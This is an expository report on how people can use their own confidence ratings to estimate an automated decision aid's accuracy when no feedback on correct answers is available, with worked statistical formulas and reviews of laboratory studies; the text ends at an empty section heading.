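# Using self-confidence in place of performance feedback when judging an automated decision aid

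## Judging a decision aid when no one reports who was right

A decision aid is an automated system that recommends an answer to someone who could also answer alone. For example, software can mark possible tumours on mammograms that a radiologist also reads. When the software's marks differ from the radiologist's own reading, the radiologist has to decide how much to rely on the software. Its past record would be the natural guide, but that record is hard to get. Only surgery gives a decisive answer on a case, as Hainguerlot, Vergnaud and de Gardelle (2018) note in *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*, and surgeons do not operate on people whose images looked clear. An admissions officer who uses a program to score applications has a similar problem, because the officer can follow the students who got in but never learns how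 the rejected applicants would have done.

Performance feedback is outside information about whether a decision or a piece of advice was correct, given for each case or as an overall rate. One possible substitute is people's confidence in their own decisions. A radiologist could use her confidence to estimate roughly how accurate she is. She could also use it to judge the software that advises her, because if the software contradicts an answer she is sure of, and right about, it has made a mistake. Hainguerlot and colleagues found some support for the general idea in an experiment on a simpler problem. They asked 65 people to work out, without feedback, which of three shapes on a screen predicted the answer to a visual task. People whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones were more likely to succeed.

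### Why the outcome stays unknown

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, give several reasons why users of AI assistants seldom get clear feedback. People mostly ask about things they do not already know, so they are unlikely to spot an error. The results of financial, dietary or career advice arrive late and may reveal little about the advice, because the success of a job application, for example, depends on much else. Some historical, interpersonal and political questions are never settled. In the admissions case, the decision also limits the feedback. The officer sees only how admitted students perform, and so can discover that the program recommended a weak student but not that it turned away a strong one.

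The same researchers measured the effect of withholding feedback. Students answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and could then change their answers. For some students the assistant argued for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, and for others in none of them. In the fifth it always argued against the student's own answer. When students saw the right answer after each conversation, the assistant with the good record persuaded 95% of them on the fifth question, and the one with the bad record persuaded 61%. Without that feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. These two pairs of figures come from separate experiments, but a third experiment, which assigned feedback at random, showed the same pattern.

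### Trust, self-trust and reliance

Those percentages measure what people did with advice, not what they thought of the advisor. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on decisions made with AI, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. People may use a system they trust little because they have no alternative, or trust one highly just because its answers match their own, without having assessed it. Reliance should also depend on whether the advice is correct. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well without being able to tell its good advice from its bad.

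Trust here means only an agent's estimate of how reliable the aid is, not other senses of the word, such as belief in someone's good intentions. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) similarly restrict the word to accuracy and competence. Reliance means acting on the aid's advice.

People can also make this kind of estimate about themselves. *Closed-Loop Adaptive Decision Support Based on Automated Trust Assessment* (van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen, 2007) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable, and that agent can be the person themselves. Self-trust is then an agent's estimate of its own accuracy over many cases of a task. Much of the human factors literature calls it self-confidence. The two estimates can be compared once they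 are on one scale. The standard account is that people go by relative trust, relying on the aid when they trust it more than themselves and on themselves otherwise. Whether they do so is a question for studies of operators.

### What a system can do with feedback

Van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen also built a program that makes this comparison, and it shows what feedback contributes when it is plentiful. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which 43 Dutch students predicted, over 101 rounds, which of three buttons would be correct. Each student completed the series twice. In every round the student picked a button, saw the pick of an aid that the experimenters had set to be about 70% accurate, and made a final choice. The interface then showed the correct button.

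The researchers ran their program over these records afterwards. It keeps a count of successes and failures for the student and another for the aid, and turns each count into an estimated probability of being correct. van Maanen (2010), in *Adaptive Support for Human-Computer Teams*, a thesis that reprints a companion paper on the system, gives the arithmetic. The program represents each agent's unknown accuracy by a Beta distribution, a curve over all values from 0 to 1, and uses Bayes' rule to shift the curve after every result. In the basic version, the estimate after *u* successes and *v* failures is

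(*u* + 1) / (*u* + *v* + 2),

which equals 1/2 before any evidence comes in. With three buttons a blind guess succeeds one time in three, so the researchers started the estimate at 1/3, and the denominator becomes *u* + *v* + 3. Suppose that after ten rounds the student has been right six times and the aid seven times. The student's estimate is 7/13, or about 0.54, and the aid's is 8/13, or about 0.62. If they now pick different buttons, the program selects the aid's. The full version also multiplies the old counts by a factor between 0 and 1 before it adds new ones, so that recent results weigh more than early ones.

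The students' final choices were right 66% of the time and the program's 70%. The gap is wider in the rounds that matter, those in which only the student or only the aid had picked the correct button. In these rounds, a little under half of the total, the students chose correctly 58.7% of the time and the program 66.4%. The program improved on the students, but always taking the aid's answer would have done almost as well, since the aid was right in 65.8% of these rounds. The counts mostly helped identify whether the student or the aid was better overall. They were little help in picking out the rounds in which the weaker of the two was right, because they give one running estimate for each and no information about the particular round.

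van Maanen and colleagues list three conditions for using a system of this kind. It must not be obvious in advance whether the human or the machine performs better. Both must be able to produce an answer, and either answer must be able to stand in for the other. And some sort of feedback must be available from which to estimate their performance. The thesis chapter concedes that outside the laboratory feedback is often late, inaccurate or incomplete.

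Without the third condition, both estimates stay at 1/3 permanently. The operator can still see whether the aid agrees, and van Maanen and colleagues treat agreement as a separate cue. If the two agree, the answer is probably correct. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the operator can't tell which from the disagreement alone. The operator's self-confidence might help with that.

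### Calibration and sensitivity

Decision confidence is an agent's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct on a single case, whereas self-trust covers more than one case. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* explains that researchers can ask people what percentage of a series they got right, or ask for a confidence rating after each item. The first question measures self-trust and the second measures decision confidence. The answers can differ, since a person can feel 80% sure on most items and still guess afterwards that about 60% were correct.

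Confidence ratings can be judged on two separate qualities, calibration and metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. In an example from *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), a person or language model that reports 75% confidence over many trials is well calibrated if 75% of those answers are correct. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates an agent's correct answers from its errors, regardless of how confident the agent is on average. People with this sensitivity are more likely to be correct when they are confident (Fleming and Lau, 2014, *How to measure metacognition*).

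Imagine three radiologists who each judge the same 100 images as showing a tumour or not, and who each get 70 right.

| Radiologist | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Calibration | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 images | 70 | perfect | none |
| B | 100% on 70 images, 99% on the other 30 | 70 and 0 | very poor | perfect |
| C | 90% on 50 images, 50% on the other 50 | 45 and 25 | perfect | partial |

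B's pattern is an extreme case from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026). B's confidence ratings perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones, even though B is almost certain that every wrong answer is right.

The difference matters once a decision aid is introduced. A knows her own accuracy exactly, but she has no reason to take one disagreement with the software more seriously than another. B would estimate her own accuracy at 99.7%. If the software were flawless, it would contradict her on exactly the 30 images she got wrong, and each time she would be 99% sure that the software had erred. Anyone with the true diagnoses could correct B's ratings by reading "99%" as "wrong", but they would then have feedback and wouldn't need her confidence. C's ratings contain less information than B's but are far more useful to someone who must take them at face value. C can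 estimate her own accuracy correctly, and when the software contradicts her, she can count it as stronger evidence against the software if she was 90% sure of her answer than if she was 50% sure.

### Three uses of one number

Suppose a radiologist is 90% confident that an image is clear, but the software flags it. Her confidence can serve three purposes, which are easy to confuse in discussions of confidence and advice.

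A user's confidence in her own judgment of an image can help her decide whether to follow the aid on that image. The surer she is, the less reason she has to follow it. Pescetelli and Yeung cite earlier findings that confident decision-makers ask for less advice and give less weight to what they receive. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that confidence and trust in the advisor together predict how far people discount advice.

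She can also use her confidence ratings to estimate her own accuracy, without using the software's output. If the ratings are well calibrated, their average over many images equals her accuracy. That average can therefore serve as the measure of self-trust, which the 2007 program had to calculate by counting successes.

Finally, her confidence can change her view of the software. If she is probably right about this image, the software that disagreed with her is probably wrong, so she has a reason to trust it a little less on the next one. Had she been 55% confident, the same disagreement would have given her almost no evidence about the software. Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people learn about an advisor from how often it agrees with them, giving more weight to answers they are confident in. They call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic; confidence-weighted agreement is a plainer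 name. The heuristic misleads her if she and the software tend to make the same mistakes, since their agreement then makes the software look better than it is.

A finding that confident people resist advice does not show that they are learning anything about the advisor. In the no-feedback experiment by Jones and colleagues, students were harder to persuade when they were surer of their answers. Each additional ten points of initial confidence was associated with about 24% lower odds of persuasion. Yet after four conversations, the students responded no less favorably to an assistant with a bad record than to one with a good record. This is weaker evidence against confidence-weighted agreement than it looks, because the design prevented that method from distinguishing the two records. Each student had answered two of the first four questions confidently and correctly and two confidently and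 wrongly, and the assistant agreed with the student on exactly two of the four whether its record was good or bad.

### The judge-advisor task

Most experiments on these questions use the judge-advisor task. A participant, the judge, answers a question and states a confidence level, receives an advisor's answer, and then gives a revised answer, usually with a new confidence level. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies of advice in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* and found that the same core sequence of opinion, advice and revised opinion is typical of the laboratory work. The judges are usually students or laypeople who decide within minutes, and most cannot choose whether to receive advice.

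Pescetelli and Yeung used a dot-comparison task. Two boxes appeared for 160 milliseconds, one with about 210 dots and the other with about 190, and participants marked which held more on a scale running from "100% sure left" to "100% sure right". The scale had no midpoint, so everyone had to choose a side. The experimenters adjusted the difference in dots to keep each person's accuracy near 71%. One of four virtual advisors, correct on either 60% or 80% of trials, then gave an opinion in a recorded voice, and the participant could move the mark. Only half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, but everyone saw their own overall percentage correct at the end of each block of trials. Even participants without trial-by-trial feedback therefore had some outside information about their own accuracy, but it could not show them which advisor was more accurate.

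The steps are the same when the advisor is a decision aid. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and answered and rated their confidence again. The task suits the study of missing feedback because the experimenter knows the correct answers and can withhold them, and because participants record their first answer before advice can influence it. In ordinary work, an aid often displays its answer first. The user then has no independent answer to compare with it, so the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the aid gives the answer the user had reached alone, is no longer meaningful.

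The usual measure of advice's effect is how far judges move towards it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* treats the size of that move as a behavioural measure of trust, and a more informative one than a yes or no. In this report's terms, the move measures reliance. It reflects both trust in the advisor and confidence in the first answer, so a judge who barely moves may distrust the advisor or may already have been sure. Pescetelli and Yeung therefore recorded the change in confidence and, after every second block, asked participants to rate each advisor's accuracy and trustworthiness from 1 to 50.

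## How confidence can replace feedback in theory, and when the estimate fails

To judge an aid by how often it agrees with her, a user needs to know how accurate she is herself, and without feedback she has to estimate that from her confidence. The agreement formula and one of the two learning rules below come from Pescetelli and Yeung. Worked figures without a named source are this report's own calculations.

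### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Take cases with two possible answers, such as "tumour" and "clear". Let *a* be the probability that the user is right and *b* the probability that the aid is right. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. With only two answers available, user and aid agree when both are right, which has probability *ab*, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The agreement rate is therefore

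*A* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

If a user is right on 70% of cases and an aid is right on 80%, they will agree 62% of the time (0.56 both right + 0.06 both wrong). If the aid is right on only 60%, they will agree 54% of the time (0.42 + 0.12). The user can therefore rank the two aids without being told any correct answers, as long as she does better than chance. If she is only guessing, she will agree with every aid half the time.

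The agreement rate by itself is a poor estimate of accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that a judge who treats it as the advisor's accuracy will underestimate her advisor unless she is always right herself. The two aids above would look 62% and 54% accurate. Even a flawless aid would look only 70% accurate, because it would contradict her on the 30% of cases she gets wrong. She could therefore never discover that an aid was better than she was.

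If she knows *a*, she can correct for this by solving the formula for *b*:

*b* = (*A* + *a* − 1) / (2*a* − 1).

With *a* = 0.7 and *A* = 0.62, this gives 0.32/0.4, or 0.8, as it should. Without *a* she is stuck, since one observed rate cannot fix two unknowns. The difficulty is easier to see if the formula is rearranged as

2*A* − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

An agreement rate of 62% fixes only the product on the right, at 0.24. The user could be 70% accurate and the aid 80%, the user 80% and the aid 70%, or the user 62% and the aid perfect. Swapping the two accuracies leaves the agreement rate unchanged but reverses the decision about whom to follow. The user's confidence can show which is more accurate, because if their ratings are well calibrated and average 70%, then *a* is 0.7 and the aid must be the better of the two.

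The correction also magnifies noise. Dividing by 0.4 at *a* = 0.7 multiplies any sampling error in the agreement rate by 2.5, and at *a* = 0.55 the multiplier is ten. After 100 cases, the 70% accurate user's estimate of an 80% accurate aid has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 4 points if the user had feedback on the same cases.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

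Statisticians run into the same shortage of equations when they want to assess several raters or diagnostic tests and have no correct answers to compare them with. One solution is to add a third rater. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, study workers who label data for small payments. They score each worker's reliability from −1 to 1, which is 2*a* − 1 in the notation used here. If only two workers do better or worse than chance, their answers reveal only the product of the two reliabilities. With three such workers there are three pairs and three products, and those are enough. Writing *p*₁₂ for the product that workers 1 and 2 reveal, the reliability *r*₁ of worker 1 follows from

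*r*₁² = *p*₁₂ *p*₁₃ / *p*₂₃.

Suppose three workers are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The pairs will agree on 62%, 66% and 74% of cases, so the products of their reliabilities are 0.24, 0.32 and 0.48. For the least accurate worker, the formula gives a squared reliability of 0.24 × 0.32 / 0.48 = 0.16, hence a reliability of 0.4 and an accuracy of 70%. Workers who were right 30%, 20% and 10% of the time would produce the same agreement rates, so Bonald and Combes also have to assume that the average reliability is positive. Halving the reliability of the most informative workers multiplies the number of cases needed by about sixteen. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, estimate the accuracies of a larger group of classifiers from the covariances between their outputs, again assuming that the classifiers err independently.

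A second solution in medicine is to add a population. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain the rules that epidemiologists credit to Hui and Walter. Each test has two unknowns, its accuracy on diseased subjects and its accuracy on healthy ones, and each population adds one more, the prevalence of the disease. Three tests on one population have seven unknowns, and the counts of the eight possible result patterns provide seven independent numbers. Two tests on two populations have six unknowns and provide six independent numbers.

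A radiologist and her software reading the same images from one hospital are two tests on one population, which gives three numbers for estimating five unknowns. Images from a second hospital would provide enough numbers to estimate the unknowns under three assumptions set out in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*: the prevalence differs between the populations, each test performs equally well in both, and the tests' errors are independent given the true disease status. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very badly if the prevalences are similar.

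Logical links between questions can also replace an answer key. If a classifier puts one item into two mutually exclusive categories, at least one of its answers is wrong. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) combined such constraints with agreement between classifiers, and their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracies on four data sets.

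Most of these methods assume that the classifiers are independent because there would otherwise be too many error rates to estimate. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) works with 13 classifiers. Allowing for every possible dependence among them would have meant estimating 8,191 error rates, more than the available equations could determine, so the paper assumes independence and estimates 13. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) argues that such solutions can fail on real samples. A classifier's accuracy on a finite test is a ratio of whole numbers, but the solution for independent classifiers contains a square root that is often irrational. When it is, the classifiers cannot have been exactly independent on that test.

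A person with one aid often has no third rater, second population or logical constraints. Lewis and Torgerson explain that a Bayesian analysis can cope with too few equations if the analyst adds outside knowledge about a test's accuracy. They insist that the analyst must be able to justify that knowledge, since it can strongly influence the result. A user's confidence is this kind of knowledge about one of the two raters, herself, and any mistake in it directly affects her estimate of the aid.

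### Two rules for learning from confidence

So far confidence has supplied a single number, the user's average accuracy. Confidence-weighted agreement uses her rating on each case.

Pescetelli and Yeung turn confidence into a substitute for feedback with this rule. When the user's confidence is *c*, the aid gets a credit of *c* if it agrees with her and 1 − *c* if it disagrees. Trust in the aid is the average of its credits. If a calibrated user is 80% sure and the aid contradicts her, the aid can be right only if she is wrong, which has a probability of 20%, so its credit is 0.2. Counting only agreements would give the aid zero for this case.

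The alternative, the likelihood rule, applies the agreement formula to each case separately. An aid with accuracy *b* should agree with an answer held at confidence *c* with probability

*cb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*).

For each candidate value of *b*, the user multiplies together the probabilities of the agreements and disagreements she has seen, then chooses the value that makes her record most probable. Suppose she is deciding whether an aid is 80% or 60% accurate, and it contradicts an answer she was 95% sure of. An 80% accurate aid would do that 23% of the time and a 60% accurate aid 41% of the time, so the odds that the aid is 80% accurate fall by 44%. If she had been 55% sure, the two probabilities would have been 47% and 49%, and the odds would have fallen by only 4%.

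The rules differ importantly in whether they can rate the aid as more accurate than the user. In a 2019 preprint of their paper, Pescetelli and Yeung wrote that weighting agreement by confidence lets a judge learn that an advisor is more accurate than she is, which counting agreements cannot do. But the model in their supplement cannot do this either, because it averages credits. The aid earns *c*, the user's confidence in her answer, when it agrees with her and 1 − *c* when it disagrees. With two options, her confidence in her chosen answer is never below 50%, so the credit never exceeds *c*. The aid's average credit therefore cannot exceed her average confidence, which is also her accuracy if she is calibrated. The two averages are equal only if the aid agrees with her every time she is more than 50% sure. If she is 70% sure on every case, an 80% accurate aid earns an average credit of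 0.55, and a flawless one earns 0.58.

According to the supplement, the model rescales each participant's ratings to spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.99 before computing credits. The ratings then average about 0.745 whatever the participant's original level, and the ceiling moves to that value. If the rescaled ratings were calibrated, a flawless independent advisor would receive an average credit of about 0.66.

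The accepted version of the paper drops the stronger claim and says the heuristic gives "more nuanced and accurate assessments of advisors". That is only partly true of averaged credits. The average credit is a worse estimate of an independent aid's accuracy than the plain agreement rate. For the aid that was 80% accurate, the average credit was 0.55 and the agreement rate was 0.62. Credits are better for ranking aids, provided the user is more confident on some cases than on others. Radiologist C from the previous section was 90% sure of half her images and 50% sure of the rest. She could use credits to tell a good aid from a poor one about as well as she could by counting agreements on twice as many images.

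The ceiling exists because *c* and 1 − *c* are the right credits only for a user who, before each case, thinks the aid is as likely to be wrong as right. If she has reason to think the aid is usually right, she should give it more credit whether or not it agrees with her. Suppose she is 70% sure of an answer and believes the aid is 80% accurate. The aid is then right with probability 0.56/0.62, or 0.90, if it agrees with her, and 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, if it disagrees. Weighted by how often each outcome is expected, these credits average exactly 0.80.

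She does not need to know the 80% in advance. She can average the simple credits to get 0.55, recompute every credit from that belief to get 0.59, and repeat this until the estimate stops rising, at 0.80. This procedure is a version of the expectation-maximization algorithm. Bonald and Combes note that Dawid and Skene applied the algorithm to rating clinicians in 1979. Here it reaches the same answer as the likelihood rule, so a small change to the credit rule would give that rule the property the preprint described.

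Pescetelli and Yeung offer the models as a proof of concept, not as a description of how participants think, so none of this counts against their account of people. Experiments with simulated advisors can test whether people behave as either rule predicts.

### How much a case without feedback is worth

Confidence can replace feedback more fully on some cases than on others. Statisticians measure what a case contributes to an estimate by its Fisher information: with many cases, doubling the information halves the variance of the estimate. For a calibrated user who applies the likelihood rule, a case held at confidence *c* contributes the following fraction of what it would have contributed with feedback:

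*b*(1 − *b*)(2*c* − 1)² / [*A*(1 − *A*)],

where *A* is now the probability of agreement at that level of confidence. For an aid that is 80% accurate, the formula gives these values.

| Confidence | Probability of agreement | Value compared with a case with feedback | Cases needed to match one with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.77 | 73% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 53% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 26% | 3.8 |
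| 70% | 0.62 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60% | 0.56 | 2.6% | 39 |
| 55% | 0.53 | 0.6% | 156 |

As a user's confidence falls, its value as a substitute for feedback falls much faster. A user who is 95% sure of her answer can check the aid almost as well as she could with feedback. At 70%, close to the average accuracy of Pescetelli and Yeung's participants, she needs nine cases to learn as much as she would from one case with feedback.

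The table also shows how much metacognitive sensitivity helps. Radiologist A was 70% sure of every image, so she learns as much about an 80% accurate aid from 100 images without feedback as she would from 11 with feedback. C learns as much from her 50 confident images as she would from 27 with feedback, and nothing from her other 50, so she learns more than twice as fast as A.

### When stated confidence is wrong

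All of these figures assume calibration, and the estimate is very sensitive to it. Suppose a user says she is 90% sure on every case but is right on only 70%, and the aid is right on 80%. They still agree 62% of the time. She puts 0.9 into the formula where 0.7 belongs, so she estimates the aid's accuracy as (0.62 − 0.1)/0.8, or 65%, instead of 80%. If she follows whichever of the two she trusts more, she will choose her own answer whenever they disagree, even though the aid is more accurate.

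The agreement rate fixes the product of the two reliabilities, so a user who overestimates her own reliability also underestimates the aid's. In this example, she needs to overestimate her accuracy by only about 4.5 percentage points, to 74.5%, before she wrongly ranks herself above the aid. Someone choosing between herself and an aid of similar quality would need to know her own accuracy very precisely, though the wrong choice would then make little difference to accuracy.

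Underconfidence inflates the estimate of the aid's accuracy in the same way. If the 70% accurate user puts her own accuracy at 65%, she will estimate the aid's at 90%. If she says 60%, the formula returns 110%, which is impossible, so she can at least tell that something is wrong. Lewis and Torgerson describe the same problem with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a standard correction for imperfect medical tests, which can return a prevalence above one or below zero. When it does, the assumed accuracy of the test must be wrong for that population. The algebra is identical, with the user as the imperfect test and "the aid is right" as the condition she is testing for.

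A user whose average confidence matches her accuracy can still misjudge an aid if her individual ratings are off. Suppose she reports 95% confidence on half her cases and 55% on the rest, but her true accuracy is 80% and 70%, respectively. Her average confidence and her overall accuracy are both 75%. But the likelihood rule relies almost entirely on the cases marked 95%, where she is overconfident, so it estimates an 80% accurate aid's accuracy at about 71%. Since that is below her 75% confidence in herself, she trusts herself over a better aid.

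Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, find the same structure in a model of people deciding which news sources to believe. Their agents never learn the truth about an issue. They compare what each source reports with the conclusions of their own reasoning, and they measure accuracy as a correlation with the truth. An agent's trust in a source settles at

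(correlation between the source and her own reasoning) / (her own accuracy).

For a given correlation, the less accurate she thinks she is, the more she trusts the source. If she doesn't know her own accuracy, many combinations of her accuracy and the source's fit the data equally well, and which one she settles on depends on her starting beliefs. This is the same two-unknowns problem, but with continuous quantities instead of right and wrong answers.

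### When user and aid make the same mistakes

The agreement formula also assumed independent errors. Let *k* be the covariance between the user being right and the aid being right, which is positive if they tend to fail on the same cases. The probability that both are right becomes *ab* + *k*, and the probability that both are wrong becomes (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *k*. The agreement rate therefore rises by twice the covariance:

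*A* = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + 2*k*.

*Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* compares two tests for the virus that causes Covid-19 and makes this adjustment separately for infected and uninfected people.

A small covariance between the user's correctness and the aid's can badly distort her estimate of its accuracy. Suppose the user is 70% accurate and the aid only 60%, with a covariance of 0.06, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.27. They agree on 66% of cases instead of the 54% expected under independence. A user who assumes independence will conclude that the aid is 90% accurate, even if her confidence is perfectly calibrated. She can also underestimate an aid that is more valuable because it tends to be right where she is wrong. If such an aid is 80% accurate and the covariance is −0.04, it agrees with her on 54% of cases, and she estimates its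 accuracy at 60%.

When a user estimates an aid's accuracy by counting how often she agrees with it, shared errors can improve the estimate. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) proves an identity that holds whether or not the errors are independent. In the terms used here, the aid's accuracy minus the agreement rate equals the user's error rate minus twice the rate at which both are wrong. The agreement rate is usually lower than the aid's accuracy, and shared errors raise it. If the aid is wrong on exactly half of the cases that the user gets wrong, the two are equal. In the paper's four-case example, the reference model, which plays the user's role, is right only half the time and badly calibrated, yet the agreement rate still equals the accuracy. A user without feedback could not tell whether her errors overlapped with the aid's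 in this way.

Gentzkow and colleagues show how shared bias misleads people whose own judgment is weak. In their model, trust in a source equals its true accuracy plus an error term:

(the agent's bias × the source's bias) / (the agent's own accuracy).

Bias here is a correlation with a political position unrelated to the truth. Suppose an agent's reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a bias of 0.1. She compares a partisan source that shares her leaning, with an accuracy of 0.1 and a bias of 0.8, and a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.45. Her trust in the partisan source settles at 0.1 + (0.1 × 0.8)/0.2 = 0.5, so she prefers it to the neutral one. Her own bias is slight, but it has a large effect on her trust because it is divided by her low accuracy.

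Their agents can become overconfident as a result. A biased agent who is unsure of her own accuracy may find that a source matches her reasoning more closely than her true accuracy would allow. Because she is certain that she has no bias, she must conclude that she is more accurate than she thought. The same could happen to a user of a decision aid. Suppose she correctly estimates her own accuracy at 70%, and the aid agrees with her on 80% of cases. The formula then gives the aid an impossible accuracy of 125%. As far as she can tell from the agreement rate, either she has underrated herself or she and the aid share errors. If she assumes that their errors are independent, she will raise her estimate of her own accuracy to at least 80% and keep trusting the aid.

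Whether confidence helps with correlated errors depends on what causes them. Suppose the radiologist and the software both do worse on blurred images. If she notices the blur and lowers her confidence, the likelihood rule gives those images little weight, and errors need to be independent only among images on which she is equally confident. But if she and the software both learned from the same mistaken textbook, their shared errors will include cases on which she is sure. The likelihood rule gives the most weight to those cases, so it will count the shared errors as strong evidence that the software is accurate.

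### When the confident cases are unrepresentative

Under the likelihood rule, the user's estimate of the aid's accuracy depends most on the cases where she is sure, which are also the cases where she least needs help. Because the rule treats accuracy as a single number, it applies an estimate based mostly on easy cases to hard ones.

Suppose a radiologist is 90% sure on half her images and 65% sure on the rest, and her accuracy matches her confidence in both groups. The software is right on 95% of the images she is more sure about and 60% of the others, so she and the software are both 77.5% accurate overall. Their errors are independent within each group. The likelihood rule nevertheless estimates the software's accuracy at about 92%. If she acts on that estimate, she will defer to the software on the images she is less sure about, where she is right 65% of the time and it is right 60% of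 the time.

She can correct this using her records, by estimating the software's accuracy separately for each level of confidence. On the images she is unsure about, she and the software agree 53% of the time, and (0.53 − 0.35)/0.3 gives the correct 60%. But this method needs many cases. After 100 unsure images, the estimate still has a standard error of 17 percentage points, and for images on which she can only guess, no number of cases would be enough.

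Rare conditions make this problem more extreme. If one image in a hundred shows a tumour, a program that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. It will agree with nearly all of a radiologist's confident "clear" readings, so its estimated accuracy will be very high. That estimate is correct for all images taken together, but it doesn't measure how well the program does on images with tumours. Lewis and Torgerson make the related point that a test's accuracy is specific to a population and is not a fixed property of the test.

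Comparing agreement across levels of confidence can also partly check the method. If the user is calibrated, the errors are independent and the aid is equally accurate throughout, then 2*A* − 1 should rise in proportion to 2*c* − 1. For the radiologist above, it should be 2.7 times as large on the sure images as on the unsure ones. It is 12 times as large, so at least one assumption has failed, though the figures do not show which. The user who said 95% and 55% would also fail the check, because her agreement barely rises with her confidence. The check would miss the user who said 90% on every case, because she has only one level of confidence. More generally, if overconfidence inflates every value of 2*c* − 1 by the same factor, agreement follows the same pattern as it would for a calibrated user with a worse aid, and only outside information about the user's accuracy could reveal the mistake.

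### Conditions for a reliable estimate

A user can rely on her confidence to estimate an aid's accuracy, and to compare it with her own, under these conditions:

1. She commits to an answer and a confidence rating before she sees the aid's answer.
2. The cases have two possible answers, or she adapts the formula. With more options, she and the aid can both be wrong and still disagree.
3. She does clearly better than chance on a fair share of the cases. Cases held near 50% contribute almost nothing.
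4. Her confidence is calibrated at each level she uses, and not only on average. Ranking several aids is less demanding: if their errors are independent of hers, it is enough that she beats chance and that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy.
5. Her errors and the aid's are independent among cases she holds at the same confidence. Shared errors on cases she is sure about do the most damage.
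6. The aid is about as accurate where she is unsure as where she is sure, or she has enough cases to estimate the two separately.
7. The aid's accuracy stays the same for as long as it takes to gather the cases, which at 70% confidence is about nine times as long as with feedback.
8. She uses the likelihood rule or an equivalent if she wants to know whether the aid is better than she is. Averaged credits can rank aids against one another but cannot place one above a calibrated user.

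## Laboratory studies of people judging their own performance without feedback

A calibrated user could learn her accuracy by averaging her confidence ratings, but people may not keep such an average, or may keep a distorted one. Psychologists have mostly studied this with simple visual tasks, in which they can set the difficulty and choose which participants are told the right answers.

### Picking the task one did better

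In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019) asked 29 people online to alternate between two tasks. Both tasks involved judging which of two boxes held more dots, and a colour showed which task each trial belonged to. Each task was either easy or difficult, and gave feedback either after every answer or not at all. After 12 trials of each task, people chose the task they thought they had done better on, knowing that a bonus would depend on their performance at it. They also rated their ability at each task.

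People got 85% right on the easy tasks and 67% on the difficult ones, with or without feedback. When neither task gave feedback, they chose the easy one more often by 28 percentage points, close to the 31-point margin when both did. So they could rank their own performances without being told any answers. But when the experimenters paired an easy task without feedback with a difficult task that had it, people chose the difficult one more often, again by 28 points, because they believed they had done better on it, although they had made more than twice as many mistakes.

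Rouault and colleagues describe this as underestimating oneself in the absence of feedback. They compared these estimates with people's estimates on tasks that had feedback, not with their actual accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the estimates were too low.

In a second experiment, with 29 new people and between 2 and 10 trials per task, someone who happened to do well on one task in a particular block was also more likely to choose it, even at the same level of difficulty. People were therefore not just judging how hard the dots looked. In a third experiment, 46 people rated their confidence in every answer on the tasks without feedback. Ratings averaged 0.80 on correct answers and 0.72 on errors, on a scale up to 1. With such a small gap, a single rating is a poor guide to whether that answer is right. Yet the difference in average confidence between two tasks predicted which one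 a person would choose. Once the researchers controlled for confidence, actual accuracy and response speed did not improve the prediction.

In *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, Katyal, Huys and colleagues (2025) replicated this result in two larger samples, of 230 and 278 people, using a memory task as well as a visual one. Average confidence again predicted people's estimates of how well they had done over a block, and adding accuracy did not significantly improve the prediction. Self-trust therefore seems to depend on accuracy only to the extent that confidence does.

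### Why feedback raises people's estimates

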